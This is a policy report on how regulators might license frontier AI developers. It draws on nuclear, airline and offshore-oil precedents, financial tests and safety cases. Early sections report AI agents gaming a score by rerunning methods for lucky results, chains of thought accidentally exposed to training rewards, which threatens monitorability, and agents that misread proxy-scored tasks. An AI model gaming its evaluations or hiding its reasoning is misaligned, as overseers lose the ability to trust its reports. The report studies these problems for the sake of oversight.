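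Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function, the procedure that scores the model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought.

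At OpenAI, the AI graders in some training runs could read chains of thought that the company meant to keep from them. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made its models harder to monitor. The safety research group Redwood reviewed OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it.

All three companies appear to have understood the danger, and their staff would probably have passed a written exam on it. But they lacked a reliable check that the training software did what they intended. Measuring Google's error still took expertise, because someone had to identify shortcuts that the model never mentioned. A less skilled company could make the same error and mistake the result for a success. Regulators also have to interpret such disclosures carefully, since a company that publishes its errors may look worse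 than one that never found its own.

### AI agents that repair measurable failures

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much technical skill can achieve when researchers can measure success. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each failure, they took a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion weights) that had the fault and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on it for up to 48 hours.

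Each agent studied the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score and tried again. It was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI model read its code to enforce these rules.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

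share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced progress across benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has a geometric mean of 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero.

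In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also outscored the 28 human researchers. On deception, they closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals. This comparison favors the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method but no chance to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The top human proposal also came much closer to the agents' result than the average proposal did, and Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over it at 20%.

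The check for side effects was fairly loose. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a winning method.

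A regulator could turn this experiment into a practical examination by giving an applicant's team a model with known faults, a fixed budget and a deadline, then scoring the repaired model on hidden tests. However, running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs only $960, plus the chips. As agents improve, a pass may be evidence of little more than access to a good agent.

Work can also score well without addressing the safety problem that the score is meant to measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, three case studies from Arcadia Impact, found that agents often misunderstood the purpose of a task when researchers used a score as a proxy for a broader question. Researchers who looked through the long logs often misjudged what had happened, which would be a problem for an examiner too. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures are so new or rare that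 nobody has a benchmark for them.

### How often experts agree about safety research

When a problem has no benchmark, much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing what to investigate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether experienced people agree on these choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests do not cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

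Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

To make a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these clearer cases 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance.

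Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they held different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21% they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the text. An examiner can avoid misreadings by taking more time, but nobody can yet check how a future AI system will behave.

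*TASTE* measured only whether experts agreed with one another. It had a small sample of ten researchers, and one reader reasonably objected that they had only about ten minutes for each proposal (90 minutes to read each batch of 15 and 60 minutes to discuss it). A licensing panel could take weeks, and more senior experts might agree more often, but a panel that agrees can still be wrong about which research would make a model safer.

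### What an examiner could grade

A licensing authority could set a demanding exam on the problems that researchers know how to measure. It might ask an applicant's staff to find a fault that officials had planted in a model, or to spot an error like Google's in a training set-up. Competent examiners would usually agree on the mark, and a company that failed would have little reason to complain.

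Examiners would find it much harder to grade an applicant's plan for showing that its next model has no hidden dangerous goals. Experts do not agree on what evidence would be enough, so the result could depend on who sat on the panel. A larger panel would help only if its members made different mistakes. Suppose each of five examiners is wrong 20% of the time. The majority will be wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

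Shared blind spots are a serious possibility in this field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents doing safety research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work. The agents would share weights and training data, and their results would share assumptions and methods. If researchers misjudge these connections, the overall conclusion can be wrong even when each piece of evidence is correct. Bowkis and colleagues add that human researchers also share systematic biases, and they expect human work on such problems to contain undetected errors too.

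Examiners could still ask applicants to state their assumptions, predict the results of their experiments and explain what would change their minds. Examiners could check the predictions later, so these would be better evidence than a polished explanation, which a company can rehearse. If examiners instead marked plans by how closely they matched their own views, they could reject a company with an unusual but sound approach and admit one that had only learned the current consensus.

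## What a financial test can and cannot show about safety

Money is the easiest part of a competence test to grade, since an accountant can check a developer's cash, debts and contracts. Examiners can usually agree on these even when they disagree about a safety plan. But a regulator has to decide what the developer needs the money for, because a financial test can serve four purposes and a developer could satisfy one and fail another.

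| Purpose | What an AI developer would have to prove | Nearest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the service running | Enough cash and reliable income to pay for staff and computing power, for at least a year | Ofgem's test of first-year funding |
| Paying for safety work | A budget for evaluations, security and monitoring that managers cannot cut when sales disappoint | The resources that the EU code of practice promises to risk teams |
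| Paying for harm | Insurance, capital or a parent company's guarantee, in proportion to the claims an accident could bring | The liability cover that EU train companies need |
| Closing down in an orderly way | A custodian for the model weights, and money to guard them and maintain safeguards | The shutdown costs that some nuclear operators must show they can meet |

These purposes can conflict. A company with just enough money for normal business would pass a test of continuity but might not be able to afford to switch off a model that turned out to be dangerous.

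### If a developer goes bankrupt

A failed AI developer would leave behind its model weights, which could be dangerous in a way that a failed energy supplier's assets are not. An insolvency administrator normally sells a company's assets to repay its creditors, and the highest bidder for the weights might have no safety team. The servers that hold the weights may belong to a cloud company that is also trying to recover unpaid bills. The engineers who maintain the filters and watch for misuse could leave for other jobs within weeks.

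To show that it could close safely, a developer would have to name a custodian able to protect the weights, and get its cloud provider to agree to keep the relevant machines running or erase them. It would need money in a separate account that creditors could not reach, to pay for security and monitoring until the custodian had switched the models off or transferred them to another licensed company. Its closure plan should also list the models that the custodian must delete. No frontier AI law yet appears to settle who would hold a bankrupt developer's weights. A closure plan can do very little if the developer has already published the weights.

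### How nuclear regulators dropped part of their financial test

American nuclear regulators argued for years about whether a company's finances indicate anything about its safety. From 1956 they required reactor applicants to be financially qualified, and in 1968 they defined the requirement. An applicant for an operating licence needed enough money, or reasonable assurance of getting it, to run the plant for five years or the term of the licence, whichever was longer, and to shut it down permanently and keep it safe afterwards.

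Judge Bork (1986), in *Coalition for the Environment, St. Louis Region v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, writes that staff reviews were "generally cursory" until the oil embargo of 1973 and the recession of 1974 left many utilities short of money. After that, applicants' finances were often disputed in licensing cases. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the court that no licensing board had ever found an electric utility financially unqualified, and its opponents did not disagree.

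In 1979 the commission's staff proposed that a utility should automatically qualify for a construction permit if it met two conditions. Its prices had to be set by a public authority or by the utility itself, and both major credit rating agencies had to rate its senior debt "A" or better. An operating licence would require only the first condition. In 1982 the commission went further and abolished the financial review for utilities at both stages, mainly because nobody had demonstrated a link between finances and safety.

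Environmental organisations sued, and in February 1984 a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the commission. The court reasoned that if finances had no connection with safety, the commission had no basis for exempting only utilities. In September the commission issued a narrower rule with a different argument. It restored the review for construction permits because several utilities had recently cancelled half-built plants. It kept the exemption for operating licences because state authorities set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's reasonable costs, including the cost of running a reactor safely.

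The commission had some evidence for this. Its staff visited seven of the authorities that set prices and analysed a national survey of the rest. They found only one case, in Arkansas, where an authority had refused money for what the utility called nuclear safety costs.

In its final rule, which a lawyer for its staff forwarded to participants in a licensing case (Wright, 1984), the commission acknowledged that it could find no clear account of why the original drafters had thought finances mattered to safety. It supposed that they had expected companies in financial trouble to take shortcuts. The commission thought a lack of money was not a hazard in itself, because an operator that could not afford to run a plant safely would have to stop. It also thought that having plenty of money did not guarantee that a company would spend it on safety. Poor training, inattention or bad management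 could make any plant dangerous, and the commission relied on other reviews and on inspections to find these problems.

Opponents went to court again, arguing that nothing required a utility to spend its income on safety, and this time they lost. Bork answered that the financial review had never examined how companies spent their money. If a utility had the funds and refused to use them, that was a problem of "management integrity", which the commission should catch outside that review. The court decided only that the commission had acted rationally, so the ruling leaves open whether companies with less money run less safe reactors.

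A hard case for this argument soon arose at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, whose lead owner filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. Opponents asked for an exception to the rule, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused. It still expected the price-setting authorities to provide enough money for safe operation, and nobody had shown it another significant link between the owners' finances and a safety problem.

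### Companies without regulated prices

Very little of this argument applies to an AI developer. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) later explained, the exemption depended on customers who had essentially nowhere else to buy electricity. An AI developer's customers can move to a competitor, and no public authority will raise its prices to pay for safety tests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. Its income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed.

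Nuclear operators without regulated prices never received the exemption. The Federal Register (2004) explains that they have to submit financial information because they cannot ask an authority to raise their prices. A frontier developer cannot do this either, so by the commission's reasoning it should face the full review, in which it would estimate its operating costs for the next five years and show how it would pay them.

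A reactor's running costs are fairly predictable over five years, unlike a frontier developer's. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and any forecast it made in 2021 would have been worthless by then. Even for reactors, the commission never demanded much precision. In 2015 it consulted on lowering the standard for new reactors from "reasonable assurance" to "appears to be financially qualified". Brock, a professor of public policy at George Washington University, supported the change.

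The commission's point about stopping also needs adjusting. A developer that runs out of money can switch off its servers, which ends the danger from customers' use of its models, but someone would still have to guard the weights from thieves.

### Airline profits and accidents

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether companies in financial trouble take shortcuts. Airlines offer better evidence, because they have more accidents and publish detailed financial accounts. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined the records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It counted an event as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft.

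Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, which is roughly the share of revenue left before interest and tax. Using the earlier year helps to separate cause from effect, since an accident can itself ruin a year's profits. The statistical model, a Poisson regression, suits rare events that come in whole numbers:

expected accidents = number of flights × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

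The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, and the year. Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, therefore had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

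This estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The link between profits and safety became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. That counts against the idea that the link exists only because some airlines have good managers who produce both.

The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. The sample had too few accidents to establish this difference firmly, but the difference was clear in records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that safety inspectors may constrain them more tightly.

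*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes later research in which a researcher named Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. An airline just short of its target may be tempted to trim safety spending, although Madsen doubted that managers did this consciously. If Madsen is right, a regulator cannot assume that the more profitable of two airlines is the safer one.

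Both studies cover airlines that already had permission to fly, so neither can show what would happen if regulators stopped checking finances at entry. Today's leading AI developers also resemble Rose's largest airlines more than the smallest. The evidence gives a regulator some reason to worry about a small developer that is running out of money, but little reason to expect the richest developer to be the safest. AI developers also often don't know how to turn money into safety, as airlines do through maintenance, training and newer aircraft.

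### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A regulator examining Anthropic's finances at the end of September 2026 would have found third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that the investment company Blackstone expected rating agencies to give Anthropic a BB+, just below investment grade.

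| Test | Anthropic's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can cash cover the next year's commitments? | $132 billion against $70 billion | Pass |
| Did it make an operating profit in the second quarter? | Profit of $974 million | Pass |
| Did it make an operating profit in the third quarter? | Loss of $567 million | Fail |
| Did it make a net profit in the third quarter? | Loss of $23.3 billion | Fail |
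| Can cash cover all its commitments? | $132 billion against $895 billion | Fail |
| Would it meet the nuclear staff's 1979 credit standard? | BB+ expected, "A" required | Fail |

These failures don't mean that Anthropic was about to collapse. It made an operating loss largely because demand exceeded its computing capacity and it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at high short-term prices. Most of its net loss over the first nine months came from non-cash changes in the recorded value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an operating margin of about 15% on the company's adjusted figures.

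The commitments run until 2045, so future sales will have to pay for most of them. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the following year, slightly less than the $70 billion due. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, the total would be about $200 billion, by Galaxus' calculation. An examiner who looks at future obligations is therefore mostly judging a sales forecast. Even the cash test's result can go out of date within weeks. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public and expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

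OpenAI would fail any test based on profit. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before. At the third quarter's rate, it would lose about $44 billion in a year. Investors can keep such a company going for a long time, so an examiner would need to see its bank balance, funding agreements and contracts before deciding whether it was likely to fail.

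Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss between June and September, but that doesn't suggest its models had become less safe. The figures also don't show how much either company spent on safety. A more useful financial question is whether a developer could afford to hold back its next model. Anthropic had committed to pay an average of nearly $6 billion a month over the coming year, whether or not it released anything. Its cash at the end of September would have covered those payments for almost two years without any revenue. Even with salaries and other bills to pay, it could clearly have afforded a six-month delay.

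A regulator could require every applicant to run this calculation, much as Ofgem requires energy suppliers to model an extreme winter. A developer that failed would have a strong financial reason to release a model before its safety team was ready. Passing would show only that the company could afford to wait. After the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve. Anthropic's accounts show that it can afford to keep this promise, but not whether it will do so when a competitor releases a better model.

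### Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns. The owners of a limited company can lose what they invested in it, but they don't normally have to pay for the rest of the damage. This weakens their reason to prevent the largest accidents.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $500 million safety measure would cut that chance to 0.5%.

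benefit to everyone = 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

benefit to the developer = 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million

The measure's benefit to society is ten times its cost, but the developer would expect to lose $450 million by paying for it. The developer would break even only if it had $100 billion to lose.

In a Substack essay on nuclear insurance, aashishreddy argues that once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay, further spending on safety does not reduce its expected costs. This is slightly overstated, because the developer in the example still gains $50 million from a lower chance of ruin. But it would gain nothing from a measure that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because either sum would bankrupt it.

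The leading developers have more to lose than the company in the example. Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and its shareholders would presumably lose much of that after a disaster. In the 1980s, consultants similarly concluded that an accident would cost a nuclear utility more than it could save by cutting corners. But while a high market value gives owners a reason to prevent disasters, it does much less to protect victims, because the shares would fall just as the claims arrived and the company might have little left to pay them.

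The motive also depends on whether victims can prove who harmed them. If the developer in the example expected a court to hold it responsible only one time in five, its benefit from the safety measure would fall from $50 million to $10 million. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' own security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse in a similar way. This would make a successful claim more likely, but the developer still could not pay more than it had.

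### Insurance and shared liability

A regulator could require developers to buy insurance before licensing them. Victims would have another source of compensation, and the insurer would have its own reasons to check the developer's work. In the American nuclear industry, insurers formed a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect plants and recommend improvements. According to aashishreddy, these inspections and the insurers' power to change premiums are an important reason for better safety. An AI insurer could likewise charge less to a developer that protected its model weights well.

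However, there may not be enough insurance available. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are already drafting broad exclusions for AI and selling separate policies for some AI risks. The article compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, which eventually became a separate market.

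Insurers would also struggle to set a price. Before expenses and profit, a fair premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by the payment. For $10 billion of cover, an annual chance of 1 in 100 gives a premium of $100 million a year, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives $1 million. Nobody has the accident records to tell which chance is closer for a frontier model. An insurer that guessed too low might fail along with the developer. Charging every developer the same premium would give none of them a reason to become safer.

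This is a serious objection to insuring catastrophes, but it does not rule out all compulsory insurance. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the main law on nuclear liability, in 1957, commercial nuclear power had barely begun, and insurers offered limited cover despite having little accident history to work from. AI insurers could also start with limited cover, for smaller and more frequent losses such as those from an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems. A regulator might learn something from the premiums about a developer's everyday care, but very little about its risk of catastrophe.

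Under the Price-Anderson system, if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's private insurance covers, all the other licensed operators have to contribute to a shared pool. Each one therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others work, and aashishreddy gives this as part of the reason the industry set up a body to police itself. The law also caps the industry's total liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get their money quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

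A pool of frontier developers would have very few members. If the five largest each promised $20 billion, together they could cover a tenth of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. They might also have to pay while the same incident was hurting their own businesses. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping new regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The members would need to inspect one another's unreleased models, or trust an independent body to do so. Foreign developers could stay outside the pool and still cause harm.

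aashishreddy wants the government to pay for any damage the pool cannot cover, and expects developers to spend too little on safety if it does not. A government guarantee would help victims, but it would not correct the developer's incentive. The company in the earlier example has $10 billion to lose whether or not taxpayers cover the other $990 billion.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI companies' safety practices, and that a cap on liability could encourage companies to adopt high standards. Developers would then have a financial reason to seek certification. But a certifier that mistakenly approved unsafe companies would give them legal protection, and it could not avoid that mistake by reading their financial accounts.

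## Testing whether an organisation can keep its work safe

Anyone who wants to build or run a nuclear reactor in Great Britain must first convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that they can control its hazards. ONR considers money and technical skill, as Ofgem does, but mainly assesses whether the company has the people, authority and working habits to keep the site safe. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains the process to applicants. This competence-based licence tests directly for safety capacity, so it is a useful model for a licence that would do the same for AI developers.

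### Getting ready to apply

A company can start talking to ONR long before it applies for a licence. These talks are optional, and the company pays for ONR's time. Officials advise it on its reactor design and on the best route to a licence. ONR can also assess a reactor design without tying it to a particular site.

The company needs a credible plan, a suitable site and secure rights to the land to enter the formal process. A power station may run for 60 years and take decades more to dismantle, so those rights may have to last several hundred years. The energy department checks the company's finances on ONR's behalf. An applicant that belongs to a larger group must show that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with its own authority, even if its parent company provides the money.

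At this point the applicant needs only enough expertise to deal with ONR and a credible plan for building the rest of its organisation before it receives the licence. Ofgem also accepts applicants with unfilled senior posts, but ONR follows the company as it develops and waits to see the results before deciding.

### Core safety capability

A nuclear licensee must keep certain knowledge, experience and resources inside its own organisation so that it always stays in control of safety. ONR calls this core safety capability. It includes:

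- a design authority, meaning a formally appointed group that understands the plant's design, knows the limits within which it is safe to run, and approves every design change
- staff with the technical ability to develop safety cases
- the ability to understand and oversee contractors' work
- enough suitably qualified and experienced persons to keep the site safe

Condition 26 of the licence allows only suitably qualified and experienced persons whom the licensee has appointed to control and supervise operations that could affect safety. ONR's *LC 26* (2025), a guide for inspectors, links these appointments to particular roles, so a good reactor physicist would not automatically qualify to supervise maintenance. The licensee lists the posts and skills it needs for safety in a document called the nuclear baseline.

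Nuclear companies buy in a lot of work, so ONR expects each licensee to be an "intelligent customer". The licensee must recognise when it needs outside help, specify the work, set the standards, supervise the contractor and judge the result. A company that has outsourced all its expertise can't do this. By law, if a contractor breaks a licence condition, the licensee is guilty too, which gives it a strong reason to watch its contractors.

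Small companies have particular trouble keeping enough expertise. ONR's *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations* covers companies that typically have fewer than 50 people in their nuclear baseline. Such a company may have only one person who can do a certain job, or one person in two important jobs. If that person leaves, the company may not be able to replace their experience immediately. Losing many people in a short time can also damage the safety culture. ONR therefore expects these companies to plan for departures and to show that anyone with two roles has time for both.

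Condition 36 requires every licensee to have adequate staff and money for safe operation, which is stricter than requiring solvency. The licensee must also control changes to its organisation. Before it cuts posts or reorganises a department, it compares the new arrangement with its nuclear baseline to check whether safety would suffer. It can't transfer the licence to another company, so a new operator has to apply for its own. ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff at first.

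Prosecutors can also charge a director personally if the company commits a health and safety offence with that director's consent or because of their neglect.

### The dossier, the rehearsal and the decision

The applicant submits its evidence in a dossier. The main items are:

- a description of the installation, and a report on why the site is suitable
- a safety management prospectus, which explains how the company will manage risks and who is responsible
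- the nuclear baseline, with details of training and skills
- arrangements for independent challenge, including a nuclear safety committee
- a safety case suited to the project's current stage, and a timetable for later ones
- plans for security, emergencies, radioactive waste and dismantling

The licence has 36 standard conditions. The company must have fully developed arrangements for complying with eight of them by the time it applies. These eight cover matters such as training, record-keeping, safety documents and organisational capability. The company must be ready to comply with several more when it receives the licence, and can leave the rest until it needs them to commission or run the plant.

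ONR may also ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the company follows its own procedures as if it already had a licence. The period should be long enough for the company to find weaknesses, correct them and try again. New companies usually need the longest period. This is a strong test because the company's own staff have to use the procedures, even if someone else wrote them. Inspectors apply the same principle after licensing. *LC 26* tells them to see how people actually do the work, and to talk to managers at several levels as well as the workers.

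ONR assesses every part of the dossier, concentrating on the greatest risks. It compares the company's organisation and safety case with ONR's published principles and technical guides. It also consults the environmental regulator, and will not normally grant a licence unless that regulator expects to issue its own permit. The company must formally confirm that it considers itself ready. Officials then write a report with a recommendation, and the chief nuclear inspector decides.

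If ONR finds serious shortfalls, it explains them and gives the applicant a chance to fix them. An applicant that still fails has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask a court to review the decision or apply again once it has dealt with the reasons for refusal.

### Why the licence can come before the full safety case

ONR can license a company before the company has finished its safety case for building the reactor. It sees an advantage in licensing early, because the later design work then takes place under the licence conditions. The company still cannot go straight ahead with construction, because ONR sets "hold points" at which work must stop until ONR has assessed new evidence and given permission.

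| Typical hold point | Evidence that ONR typically needs |
|---|---|
| First concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety | A pre-construction safety report for that site |
| Commissioning, including the arrival of nuclear fuel | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety reports |
| First chain reaction in the reactor | A safety case for operation |

A nuclear site licence is therefore largely a judgement about the organisation. ONR makes its main judgements about the plant at the hold points, so it doesn't have to assume that a competent organisation will design a safe reactor.

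### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

European offshore oil licensing was slower to assess applicants on safety. Under a 1994 directive, authorities judged companies partly on their technical and financial capability, while safety regulators dealt with the installations separately. In Britain, for example, a fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and the country began requiring a safety case for each offshore installation in the early 1990s.

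In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well. A company in BP's position needed to be an intelligent customer in ONR's sense, able to check work it had paid others to do.

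The EU responded with Directive 2013/30/EU. When authorities assess an applicant's technical and financial capability, they must now consider the hazards of the area, the stage of the work, the applicant's ability to pay for an accident, and any available information about its safety and environmental performance. Member states must also keep safety regulation separate from the economic development of oil and gas, so that officials who want more drilling do not also judge whether it is safe.

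Past performance is better evidence in this industry than in frontier AI, because oil companies drill similar wells many times.

### Whether safety culture goes with safe operation

ONR's test assumes that a well-run organisation is more likely to run a safe plant. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) looked for evidence of this at American nuclear plants. They used a survey of safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how much weight people give to safety when it conflicts with other goals. Nearly 2,900 employees took part at 63 sites, almost every nuclear power site in the country. The researchers compared each site's results with measures of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and government inspectors' findings.

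Sites with better survey results tended to perform better on several measures over the same period. The correlations were modest, and the evidence that the survey could predict later performance was weaker. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed weak relationships. Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave most of the difference between sites unexplained:

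share unexplained = 1 − 0.4² = 84%

The study also can't show what caused what. A poor safety culture may lead to more shutdowns, but a year of shutdowns and critical inspections may also make employees think less of their managers. All the sites already had licences and regular inspections, and none had a severe accident during the study. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a survey would separate safe from unsafe newcomers.

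Employees might also answer a survey differently if their company's licence depended on the result. A regulator could reasonably use a confidential survey to decide where to investigate further, but setting a pass mark would give managers a reason to coach their staff.

### What an AI developer would have to show

An AI developer could produce evidence for most of ONR's requirements. The regulator would have more trouble deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

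| What ONR looks for | What an AI developer could show | Standard in current AI laws or the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling mind | The laboratory can refuse a release that its parent company wants | No specific standard |
| Staffing baseline | A list of posts that matter for safety, with deputies and reserved computing power | The EU code asks for suitable resources but sets no amounts |
| Suitably qualified and experienced persons | Named people with proven skill who approve large training runs, evaluations and safeguards | The EU code asks for skilled evaluation teams, but no recognised qualification exists |
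| Design authority | A team that knows how the company trained the model and approves each significant change | No specific standard |
| Oversight of contractors | Staff who can check the work of data suppliers, cloud companies and outside evaluators | No specific standard |
| Independent challenge | A safety committee that can stop a release | The EU code asks for clear responsibilities but does not require this power |
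| Control of organisational change | A review of the effects before the company cuts or moves safety staff | No specific standard |
| Shadow working | A rehearsal of the whole release process, using a model with planted faults | No specific standard |

Examiners should look most closely at the power to stop a release. The developer should name the people who have this power, and their deputies. An examiner would ask whether the chief executive can overrule them, whether anyone has to record the reasons for overruling them, and how often they have stopped a release. If they have never objected to one, the company may have been very careful, or these people may have little real power. A rehearsal with a planted fault could help show which explanation is right.

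AI developers would find it especially hard to create an equivalent of the nuclear design authority. Reactor engineers can explain why each safety system is there and what it should do. An AI team can record the training data, the rewards and every later change, but it often can't explain why the finished model behaves as it does. Overseeing contractors is also getting harder, because developers now give some of their safety research to AI agents. A competent developer would need people who can tell when an agent's work is wrong.

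ARI points out that no American law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An AI regulator would therefore have to write much of what ONR already has in its principles and guides. Until it did, two examiners could disagree about whether the same safety committee was independent enough.

### What a safety case adds

Even a very good organisation can build a model that is too dangerous to use. A safety case addresses this possibility because it is about one system in one setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an example for a model that anyone with a free account can use:

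- **Objective:** The chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year.
- **Argument:** The system is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
- **Evidence:** Evaluations, reports from outside red-teamers, and experts' views on which capabilities would be dangerous.
- **Scope:** The stated safeguards and form of access, with a margin for improvements in the model. Once the improvements exceed the margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

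Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. It could never do so from experience alone, just as 20 safe releases prove little. A record of *n* years without a disaster rules out only yearly risks above roughly 3/*n*, so to meet the objective in this way the developer would need:

3 ÷ *n* = 1 ÷ 10,000,000, so *n* = 30 million years

The safety case therefore depends heavily on the reasoning that connects test results with harm in the real world.

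An organisational test can check whether a company follows its published risk framework. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case must also show why following the framework keeps the risk from a particular system acceptably low. For example, if the framework sets a limit on a model's hacking ability, the developer must explain why models below that limit are safe enough to release.

A safety case also depends on the organisation that makes it. In the example, an AI assistant watches for misuse and reports suspicious activity to staff. If nobody has time to read the warnings, the argument fails. This is a strong reason to require both tests. A regulator could follow ONR's sequence by licensing the developer before training, then requiring one safety case before the developer uses the model internally and another before release.

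Critics argue that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are very difficult to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues accept that the methods for making safety cases for frontier AI are immature, and that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable one for much more dangerous systems.

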